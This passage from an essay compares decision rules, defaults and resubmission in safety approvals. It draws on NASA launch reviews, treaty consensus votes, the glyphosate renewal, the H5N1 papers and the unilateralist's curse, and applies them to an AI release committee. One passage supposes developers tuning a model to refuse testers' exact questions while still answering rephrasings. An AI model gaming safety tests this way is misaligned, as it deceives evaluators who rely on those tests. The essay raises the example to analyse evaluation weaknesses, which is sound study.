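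According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare to take the images and cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had tried to find out who wanted them. She asked three members of her team and a flight director whether there was a "requirement" for the images. None of them had asked for any or could identify a requirement, so Ham told others that nobody had one. She never directly asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the damage.

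The engineers then heard that managers would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need." When the Board later asked them what that meant, most shrugged. They needed images to show that the damage was serious, but to get them they first had to show that it might be. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible," printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

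Ham had reasons for refusing the images. According to one account in the Board's report, she thought nothing could be done even if they showed damage. Other managers expected the images to be too poor to help, and the shuttle's tile expert expected only shallow gouges. But the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its main contractors had tried to find out how good the images would be. It later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

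The safety office did not provide an independent check either. Two safety officials heard about a possible request for images. One of them, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, left the matter to the shuttle's managers. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of its report, the Board found that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. Approval from a safety officer who defers to the programme adds little protection, as does a vote from a committee member who always votes yes.

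The Board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the text Spaceflight Now reprinted. Several people in the organisation were worried, but managers settled the question by asking a different group.

### Separate authority and written dissent

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it, so that a programme manager worried about the schedule could not cut its budget. NASA eventually settled on separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which work with the project and report to their own superiors. A project manager who wants to waive a technical requirement now needs the agreement of people the project does not control.

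NASA also made readiness reviews more explicit. The chair polls the organisations involved, and their representatives sign a certificate or refuse to. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or formally dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, then take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator, the head of the agency.

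This process would have helped Boisjoly more than a right to speak, since he had already spoken. It might have taken his objection past Mason and Reinartz to officials who could compare it with the managers' reasons. But it still depends on someone being willing to file an objection, and Rocha wrote one but did not show it to the managers above him.

A formal dissent is not a veto. It stops a manager from hiding a disagreement, but the Administrator can still approve the launch.

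### STS-121: two no votes and a launch

In June 2006, NASA held a two-day readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Foam had come off the tank again during the first flight. Engineers had since removed the ramp that shed it, but about 34 smaller foam-covered brackets, known as ice-frost ramps, remained. O'Connor, still NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted against launching until engineers had redesigned these brackets, and declined to concur on the flight's certificate of readiness. Spaceflight Now reported that STS-121 would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classified as an unacceptable risk.

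They had support elsewhere in the agency. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group, drawn from three NASA centres, that also called the risk unacceptable. The group wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program," which is a longer period than one flight. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1% on each of sixteen flights, the chance of losing at least one would be about 15%. Somebody could reasonably accept a 1% risk on one flight and still find a 15% risk over sixteen flights alarming.

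NASA Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that he did not accept the foam's rating of "probable/catastrophic." He also argued that a long delay would force the agency to hurry later, because it planned to retire the shuttles in 2010 and still needed them to finish the International Space Station.

There was also an engineering case for flying. Spaceflight Now reported that when NASA tested a redesigned ice-frost ramp in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions. Shuttle programme manager Wayne Hale wanted to test one change at a time. *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight*, a Space.com article, quotes him as saying that NASA needed to fly to confirm it had made the first change correctly. Engineers thought the old ramps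 could not shed a piece heavier than 0.2 pounds, but they could not prove it.

O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal. In a joint statement quoted by NASA (2006), they said they believed the crew could return safely, even though they wanted the ramps redesigned before launch. If foam damaged the shuttle, Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the space station until a rescue. Scolese called that "undesirable" but viable, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. The plan relied on finding any serious damage before re-entry, which NASA had failed to do for Columbia.

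The two men thought the risk to the vehicle was too high but the risk to the crew was acceptable, and a single vote of go or no-go could not express both views. News reports disagreed about what they had meant. According to one Spaceflight Now story, they opposed the launch, but according to Harwood's, they did not. A committee can avoid this confusion by voting separately on each kind of harm, which is especially useful if it considers one far worse than another.

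O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times that he voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin. His vote sent the approval up for a second look, a step no one had taken in 1986. If his vote had been an absolute veto, he might have hesitated to use it over a risk he could accept.

Discovery flew on 4 July 2006 and landed safely, but that does not settle who was right about the risk. The case shows that the reforms made dissent visible but did not make the launch rule stricter. Griffin could overrule both of NASA's most senior technical officials, so any protection from requiring their approval depended on his judgement of when to go ahead without it.

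### Starliner: a unanimous refusal

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first flight with a crew. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA and Boeing spent the summer disagreeing about whether it could bring the astronauts home. Boeing thought it could. On 24 August, NASA decided to send Starliner back empty, and all the NASA representatives polled supported that choice. Starliner landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

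This time the contractor could argue for flying but could not make the decision. NASA also had a safe place for the crew to wait and another way to bring them home. Refusing was therefore much easier than it would have been with no other spacecraft available, so the case is weak evidence that a similar committee would refuse under more pressure.

NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, revealed much more serious problems than the final poll had suggested. The agency classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Investigators described disagreements over the return that led to unprofessional conduct while the astronauts were still in orbit. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, said that NASA had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. The leadership and decision-making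 troubled him more than the faulty hardware.

NASA later condemned the process that led to this unanimous vote. The minutes of the final meeting would not have shown the problems with that process, just as Kilminster's fax did not show the argument at Thiokol.

### Artemis II: critics without a vote

Before NASA sent astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, it had to decide whether the heat shield on their Orion capsule was safe enough to fly. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas trapped inside the material had cracked it, and a separate team that reviewed the investigation agreed about the cause. In December 2024, NASA announced that it would keep the shield already built for Artemis II and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the problem.

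Some former astronauts still objected. The most prominent was Charles Camarda, a heat shield expert who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. In January 2026, Isaacman invited critics to question the responsible engineers about their analysis at a meeting that journalists could attend. Isaacman left confident in the shield, but Camarda remained unconvinced. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts, came to accept the decision to fly.

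Isaacman's meeting gave the critics a better hearing than Boisjoly had, because the head of the agency heard their objections in person and outsiders could report them. But the critics had no vote, and by then the capsule was already on top of its rocket and replacing the shield would have meant a long delay. Hearing from dissenters at that stage can expose a fatal error, but they must persuade someone who would have to undo years of work. If NASA had given them the same access before choosing to keep the shield, agreeing with them would have been much less disruptive.

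The mission flew in April 2026 and returned its crew safely, though, as with STS-121, that does not settle the argument.

### Launches that did not happen

Challenger and Columbia alone can't show whether NASA should have stopped whenever an engineer objected, because investigators study disasters far more closely than ordinary flights and search the records knowing what went wrong. Aldrich told the Commission that polls of engineers had probably often found disagreement. Nobody has counted how many launches went ahead over a serious objection and ended well. If engineers had objected before one shuttle flight in three, and their objections had been unrelated to the danger, there would still have been a one-in-nine chance that both lost shuttles flew over an objection.

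Some objections are better evidence than others. Mason could not remember Thiokol ever having initially advised NASA not to launch before 1986, so its advice that year was a rarer warning than one engineer's doubt. Lucas and the launch director testified that they would have objected or stopped the launch had they known the engineers' position. But they said this after seven people had died, and Lucas admitted that he had the benefit of testimony he had heard since. Aldrich said more cautiously that he would have reviewed the question but did not know what he would have decided.

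Wrongly refused launches are even harder to study. If Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation and Challenger had flown on a warmer day, the records would probably show an expensive delay caused by engineers who couldn't prove their case, and nobody would have learned that they had saved seven lives. Refusing a launch also usually changes the conditions for the next attempt. NASA postponed Challenger's 27 January launch because of high crosswinds, and the next morning was far colder than any on which a shuttle had flown.

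## What happens when the required votes are not reached

The default outcome when a proposal falls short of the required votes can matter more than the number of votes required. When a NASA review ends without approval, the shuttle stays on the ground. But many hazards are already in use when a committee first votes on them, and a failed vote leaves them in use.

### The same rule with the default reversed

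Under a unanimity rule, a single objector can keep the default in place. This stops a hazardous activity if the activity needs the committee's approval, but lets it continue if the committee must approve a restriction on it.

Suppose the AI company has already released its model and the seven staff are voting on whether to withdraw it. They are as reliable as before, so each votes to withdraw 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The table compares this vote with the earlier one on release.

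| | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard needs permission (a vote to release) | One objector stops the release. The public gets 0.02% of dangerous models and 21% of safe ones. | The public gets 12.6% of dangerous models and 96.7% of safe ones. |
| The restriction needs permission (a vote to withdraw) | One objector keeps the model in use. The public keeps 91.8% of dangerous models and over 99.9% of safe ones. | The public keeps 12.6% of dangerous models and 96.7% of safe ones. |

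Requiring all seven members to agree on a withdrawal has the same effect as letting any one of them approve a release. At a cost ratio of 300, the average loss is 27.5 per model, compared with 0.72 when a release needs all seven votes. Under majority rule, the default makes no difference if all seven vote, because either side wins with four votes. The default matters more the further the rule is from a simple majority. A company whose charter requires unanimity for "all major safety decisions" would have its strictest rule for releasing models and its most permissive rule for keeping them in use.

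### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals with 167 parties, belongs in the bottom left of the table. Once a chemical is listed in its Annex III, exporters need the importing country's informed consent before they ship it, but the chemical is not banned. The parties add chemicals by consensus, so a single party can block a listing, as Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* notes. If one does, trade in the chemical continues without the consent procedure.

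Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer of the lung, larynx and ovary, according to the World Health Organization. The treaty's expert committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met every criterion. But Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected, and it has still not been listed. It has waited longer than any other listing the committee has recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 May 2025* (2025).

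At the latest conference, in Geneva in May 2025, 33 countries and the European Union spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) names six countries that opposed it: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India, Belarus and Laos. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence of harm, and several others pointed to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting, due in 2027.

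The group of objectors keeps changing. Only Russia, India and Kyrgyzstan objected in both 2006 and 2025. Iran had switched to supporting the listing by 2025. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, reports that Pakistan opposed it in 2023, but Pakistan was not among the objectors in 2025. Belarus had only just joined the treaty when it objected. Winning over one government achieves little if another takes its place, and in a large group another probably will. If each of 167 parties had an independent 2% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 3% of the time.

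In 2023 a group of countries proposed a new annex to the Rotterdam Convention for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. Parties that ratified the change could have added chemicals to the annex by a three-fourths vote (Rotterdam Convention, 2023). But creating the annex also required a three-fourths vote. In a secret ballot, 92 of 132 parties (70%) supported it, seven votes too few, according to *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). When a proposal to change the default fails like this, the old default stays in place.

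In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed a change in the other direction, which would have allowed the conference to drop any agenda item after three meetings without a decision. Objectors could then have turned a delay into something close to a permanent refusal. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

Consensus is sometimes reached after a long delay. The same conference listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, that had waited about ten years, while eight other chemicals stayed off the list. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) suggests that this is because countries that used the two pesticides had been blocking them, whereas producing countries are blocking nearly all of the remaining eight. A country that uses a chemical may agree to list it if shown an alternative, but a country that produces it would be agreeing to hurt its own exports.

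The objectors also argue that a listing can act as a ban in practice. Some private certification schemes treat it as one, and Argentina complains that its farmers then lose access to markets. Observers at the conference doubted this, since certifiers had put many pesticides on their own lists before the treaty did. A failure to list can also be taken as a sign of safety. The Swiss aid group Solidar Suisse and some unions suggested that the asbestos lobby uses the missing listing of chrysotile in this way.

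### Talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also works by consensus. Its member governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. Until they agree on new rules, states may develop these weapons subject only to the general laws of war.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Midway through the week, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). If all 98 supporters were parties, they were 77% of the membership, a larger share than the failed Rotterdam amendment had needed.

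Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. The supporters first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon this became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. By two in the morning it was an "instrument" of unsettled legal force that would still include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three the text contained neither, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

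States failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. An expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and then recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the process requires consensus, the states that blocked negotiations can block the next step too.

The concessions went one way because the default was no text. Russia and the United States would lose nothing they wanted if the talks ended that way, while the majority had come for a text and kept giving up parts of it to get one. A supporter of consensus would answer that a treaty adopted over the objections of major military powers would not bind them. Other governments negotiated bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either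 ban. Those treaties restrict the countries that signed and may shame some that did not. A consensus rule can produce a treaty that binds every country, but none of them is restricted until they all agree.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States raised the same problem in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, but the Security Council would have to impose it, and a permanent member could veto action against itself. Baruch therefore insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

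The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone set up controls. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had its veto, and it never took effect. The default was that every country could build its own bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

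Baruch was asking a state to give up its veto through a procedure in which it could still use that veto. Some American officials also doubted that the demand was worth the trouble. Dean Acheson, who had led the work on an earlier version of the plan, thought that punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with the veto more cleverly, by reversing the default. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help bring the sanctions back but could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this clause in August 2025, the Council did not adopt a resolution to stop it, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China disputed that this was legal. A company that releases a model on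 conditions could use a similar rule, under which access ends a week after testers report a serious breach unless the committee votes to continue it.

### Glyphosate

A deadlock can also mean that someone else makes the decision. The European Union approves the active substances in pesticides for limited periods, and its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire on 15 December 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed renewing it for ten years. Accepting or rejecting the proposal required a qualified majority of the member states, meaning at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the population.

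In October 2023, 18 EU states voted to renew the approval of glyphosate, three voted against, and six abstained, including Germany and France. Nutrition Insight's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote* (2023) describes the 18 as 55.03% of member states, but they were two-thirds of the 27, so that figure must be their share of the population. The required share was 65%, about ten points higher. At the appeal vote in November, Italy moved from yes to abstention, according to GMWatch's *I very much regret this*. That left 17 states in favour, with about 42% of the population.

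The law then required the Commission to decide before the approval expired, but did not require it to renew. In answers reprinted in EUbusiness' *Renewal of the approval of glyphosate* (2023), the Commission said it would renew because the EU's food safety agency had found no critical areas of concern. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023), extends the approval to December 2033 and records that neither committee of member states delivered an opinion.

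The seven abstentions, any one of which would have stopped the approval under strict unanimity, helped to pass the choice to the Commission, whose preference everybody already knew. Voting no would not have changed the result, because the seven abstainers and the three opponents would have made only ten states, and a rejection needed fifteen.

This doesn't show that the renewal was a false approval. The EU's chemicals agency had also concluded that glyphosate does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, and governments can abstain because a substance is unpopular at home rather than because they have evidence against it. If deadlock had meant a ban, such abstentions could have removed a product that the agencies had cleared. But the evidence had gaps. The food safety agency could not finish assessing residues in crops grown the following season on treated land, and the Commission left each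 country to consider that question. At the end of October 2026, the EU's General Court had still not ruled on a legal challenge to the renewal, according to *Glyphosate* (2026) by Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought the challenge.

Delay also favoured glyphosate. When reviewers needed more time in 2022, the law obliged the Commission to extend the existing approval because the manufacturers had not caused the delay. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports that the member states deadlocked over that extension too. Glyphosate stayed on sale for another year. A slow review has the opposite effect on a new pesticide, because it keeps the product off the market.

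An expiry date limits this advantage, because the manufacturer has to submit new evidence to renew the approval. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to drop expiry dates for most active substances. The campaign group PAN Europe lists glyphosate among 49 synthetic pesticides that would then have unlimited approval, in *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026). The Commission could still reopen a case at any time, but somebody would have to persuade it to. By the end of September 2026 the member states had opposed unlimited approvals, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (2026). In late November medical societies were warning about the consequences for health, according to Maurin's *EU-Pläne zu Pestizidzulassung* (2026).

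### Advice on the bird flu papers

The default matters just as much when a committee can only advise. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams wanted to publish, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for its opinion. In December the board advised the journals *Nature* and *Science* to print the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

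In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions from Fouchier's paper after some further changes. The government agreed, and both papers appeared within three months. One of the six who voted against, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the government that the March meeting had been set up to produce that result.

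The board could not have stopped the experiments, which were finished before it saw them, and it had no power to stop the papers. It advised the government, which could only ask the journals to hold back unclassified research, and the journals chose to wait. Without any advice, the papers would have been published by default, so the December recommendation gained about three months, during which the researchers clarified their results and the board heard new evidence.

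The twelve members who favoured publication were exactly two-thirds of the eighteen who voted. If the board had needed unanimity, the result would have depended on which question it voted on. The other six could have blocked a recommendation to publish, leaving the December advice standing, while the twelve could have blocked a recommendation to withhold the details.

Flu researchers and the Dutch government had more influence over what happened. The researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted a year. The government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. Until it granted the licence in April, the default was that he could not send it.

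### A default of "no" for the most advanced AI

A company in the United States can generally train and release an AI model without a licence, so anyone who wants to stop it has to act. Several proposals would require approval first. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of the most sophisticated models to get a licence from an independent body.

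The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would stay until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the statement in October 2025. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

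An open letter from the same institute in March 2023 had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. A fixed-length pause ends on its date even if nobody has learned anything, whereas a conditional ban lasts until its condition is met, which puts the burden of meeting it on those who want to build.

Critics object that the condition might never be met, because researchers cannot study a system that nobody is allowed to build. How much this matters depends on what researchers can learn during the delay. Suppose that the harm from a dangerous system would be 300 times the benefit of a safe one, that each year of delay loses 2% of that benefit, and that one year of research would settle whether the system is safe. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.007%, which is a fiftieth of the 0.33% at which a person would refuse outright.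 If the year of research settles nothing, people face the same choice with 2% of the benefit gone, and after fifty such years none would be left. The case for the ban is much stronger if scientists can learn about stronger systems by studying weaker ones, but nobody knows how much they can learn this way.

It is also unclear who would decide that scientists agree. The statement sets no percentage and names no body to count the votes. It almost certainly doesn't mean consensus in the diplomatic sense, because a few of any thousand scientists would probably object even to a safe system. A rule requiring 90% of them to agree would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose the thousand. A panel drawn from AI companies might agree long before a panel of their critics did, and Thiokol's managers showed how easily choosing the voters can decide the result. Even an honest 90% could share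 an error if they had all relied on the same tests.

Experts agreed about chrysotile, but governments still could not act because those with a commercial interest disputed the evidence. Under the proposed ban, disputes would instead keep the hazard off the market. This appeals to people who fear a catastrophe, but it would also let a rival company or a determined minority block a safe system for years.

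A ban on superintelligence could forfeit very large benefits. If a safe superintelligence would find cures for common diseases, people it could have saved will die during the delay. Supporters of a ban can answer that it would still allow narrower medical AI, and that a delayed cure can still arrive, whereas a catastrophe might leave nobody to receive it, but neither point helps patients who die in the meantime. The two sides disagree about how the harm of a catastrophe compares with the harm of delay, and no voting rule can settle that.

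Until governments adopted the ban, development would still be permitted by default. A state that wanted to keep building could refuse to sign, or demand consensus and then withhold it, as Russia did in Geneva. If only the more cautious countries signed, development might move to the less cautious ones. A company can set the default for its own models without anyone else's consent, but not for its competitors' models.

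## Repeated submissions and several independent approvers

A committee's refusal isn't final if the proposal can be submitted again. If the AI company's seven staff vote against a model in March, its developers can resubmit it in April, and the committee has to approve it only once. Nobody resubmits a model that the committee has already approved. Resubmission can therefore correct false rejections, but it doesn't correct false approvals and can add more of them.

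### Asking until the answer is yes

Let a be the chance that the committee approves a dangerous model at one meeting. If the votes at different meetings are independent, the committee refuses the model r times in a row with probability (1 − a)ʳ. The chance that it approves the model at least once is

1 − (1 − a)ʳ.

When a is small, this is roughly r times a, so five attempts make a false approval about five times as likely. With the error rates used so far, the seven staff would produce these results:

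| Required votes out of 7 | Dangerous models approved, one attempt | Dangerous models approved, up to five attempts | Safe models approved, one attempt | Safe models approved, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 49.0% | 96.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 85.2% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.38% | 1.9% | 57.7% | 98.6% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 0.11% | 21.0% | 69.2% |

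With repeated submissions, majority rule stops only about half of dangerous models, while unanimity still stops nearly all of them. At a cost ratio of 300, requiring six votes was the best rule for a single attempt, but unanimity is best for five. With five attempts, unanimity has an average loss of 0.31 per model, compared with 0.58 for six votes and 14.7 for a majority. This is also lower than the 0.49 for six votes with one attempt, because five meetings give the company thirty-five judgements instead of seven.

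The table assumes that the members make a new judgment on each submission. If the same seven people reread the same reports and vote as they did before, a majority will approve 12.6% of dangerous models no matter how many times the developers resubmit them. Real committees probably approve between 12.6% and 49% of them.

An approval that follows a refusal is weaker evidence of safety than an approval at the first attempt. If 10% of all models are dangerous, a model approved by majority rule on the first vote has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. The chance is 28% if the committee first refused the model and then approved it on a fresh vote. Under unanimity, a refusal is only weak evidence of danger, because the rule also blocks most safe models. The odds that a model is safe are about 6,800 to 1 after approval at the second attempt, compared with 8,630 to 1 after approval at the first.

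A company that counts only the latest vote ignores the evidence from the earlier one. Suppose it requires six yes votes, and a model gets two at the first meeting and six at the second. The company would release the model, even though eight yes votes out of fourteen give odds of only 12.5 to 1 that it is safe. If the model hasn't changed, the company should combine the votes from both meetings. At a cost ratio of 300, it would then need ten yes votes out of fourteen to release the model.

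### What changes between the votes

Developers will usually say that they have fixed the problem, and if they have, the old votes should count for less. But resubmitted models come from the refused ones, and under majority rule 74% of those are dangerous. Repairs would have to make about 87% of the dangerous ones safe before a second-attempt approval deserved as much trust as a first. If repairs make half of them safe, 7% of the models approved at the second attempt will be dangerous.

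Sometimes the developers only tune the model to pass the tests. For instance, they might train it to refuse the testers' exact questions while it still answers the same questions in other words. Suppose that each round of tuning raises a member's chance of missing the danger by ten percentage points, from 30% at the first attempt to 70% at the fifth. Over the five attempts, unanimity would then let through 11.7% of dangerous models, nearly as many as a single majority vote, while majority rule would let through 99%.

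Members can also tire. Suppose the evidence never changes, but at each new meeting one in five of the remaining doubters gives in permanently. By the fifth meeting, all seven members will have accepted 9.4% of the dangerous models, up from 0.02% at the first. Each doubter may have a respectable reason for giving in, such as not wanting to hold up colleagues for a fifth month.

A release committee can protect itself by asking developers to state what they changed and having testers check the change with questions the developers have not seen. It can also limit the number of attempts. To keep the total chance of a false approval at 1% over five independent attempts, the chance on each vote must be no more than about 0.2%, which only unanimity achieves in the example. Developers can easily evade a limit if a new name resets the count, so the company has to decide when a successor, such as the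 successor to OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, counts as a new proposal.

### The unilateralist's curse

Asking five bodies the same question has the same effect as asking one body five times, if any of the five can say yes for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person's misjudgment was enough to bring them into the country.

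In the model, each of N agents wants to act only if an initiative would do more good than harm. Its true value is V, which nobody knows. Each agent sees V plus a random error and acts if the total is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, then an agent acts on a harmful initiative with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of the N acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

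Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone would make the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

In the model, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even though no agent is selfish or biased towards action and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, because a larger group's average estimate tends to be closer to the truth while its highest estimate tends to be further above it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize usually wins it and overpays.

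### Ways to lift the curse

The agents can begin by sharing their data and reasoning. This may fail if they don't know who else is considering the same step, or if the information is itself hazardous. A scientist who has found a way to make a virus more dangerous can't safely consult every laboratory that might also find it. Agents who have shared everything may still disagree.

Agents who cannot talk to each other can reason like a pivotal committee member, each assuming that nobody else would act. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an agent deciding alone should act if it estimates the action's value at anything above zero. With one other agent, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with three others it rises to 1, which is as large as the typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the unilateralist's curse affects only agents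 who fail to make this correction. Making it properly requires some idea of how many other agents there are and how they will behave.

The third remedy is for each agent to defer to the group's decision even when they disagree with it. The agents could follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't vote, each could act only if they believe most of the others would approve. In the example with five agents and a value of −1, a majority vote lowers the chance of a harmful act from 58% to 3%. Even an arbitrary rule that lets only the tallest person decide would lower it to 16%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

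It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the group excludes the public who would bear the harm and anyone who didn't prepare because they thought the project too dangerous. For example, a vote among companies that can build the most advanced AI would exclude any company that had decided not to try. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether participants who intend to go ahead regardless of the result should vote at all.

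*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, objects that the historical record does not support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, noting that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it, and that dissidents have started a good deal of scientific progress. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that they partly corrected for the curse. The objection is strongest where a bad idea does limited damage and a good one can spread, but it is weak where an act could cause a catastrophe, because one failure can outweigh many successes.

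### Five careful companies

Suppose each of five AI developers has an independent 3% chance of releasing something catastrophic in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The 3% already accounts for each developer's voting rule, so a developer can require unanimity, follow that rule perfectly and still face a 14% risk from the group as a whole. If one developer reduced its chance to zero, the total would fall only to 11.5%. To bring the total to 3%, each developer would have to cut its chance to about 0.6%.

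There may be more than five companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If each of these 12 companies had a 3% chance of a catastrophic release, the chance of at least one would be 31%. The risk also accumulates over time. Five companies that each ran a 3% risk every year for five years would have a 53% chance of at least one catastrophic release.

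Shared errors weaken a unanimous committee, but they reduce the total risk when several companies can each release alone, because they make it less likely that at least one errs. If all five companies relied on the same tests and always made the same decision, the total risk would be 3% instead of 14%, though if they erred, all five would release.

### When any one body can block

Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse. If any one of several agents can block an initiative, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group blocks too many good ideas. With five agents and an initiative with a value of +1, somebody blocks it 58% of the time. Their oldest example is the Norse god Baldr, who could have returned from the dead if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the veto in the UN Security Council, although some vetoes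 reflect national interests more than honest errors about the common good.

The same thing would happen to AI models if several bodies had to approve each one. If five bodies each required five votes out of seven, and judged independently, only 45% of safe models would get approval from all five. A useful medical model could be rejected because one body misread a test.

The two problems are mathematically the same, but when the cost ratio is high, wrongly blocking a model matters much less than wrongly approving one. When the initiative is itself a safeguard, as in the talks on asbestos and autonomous weapons, blocking it is the more dangerous error.

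### How one release lowers another company's bar

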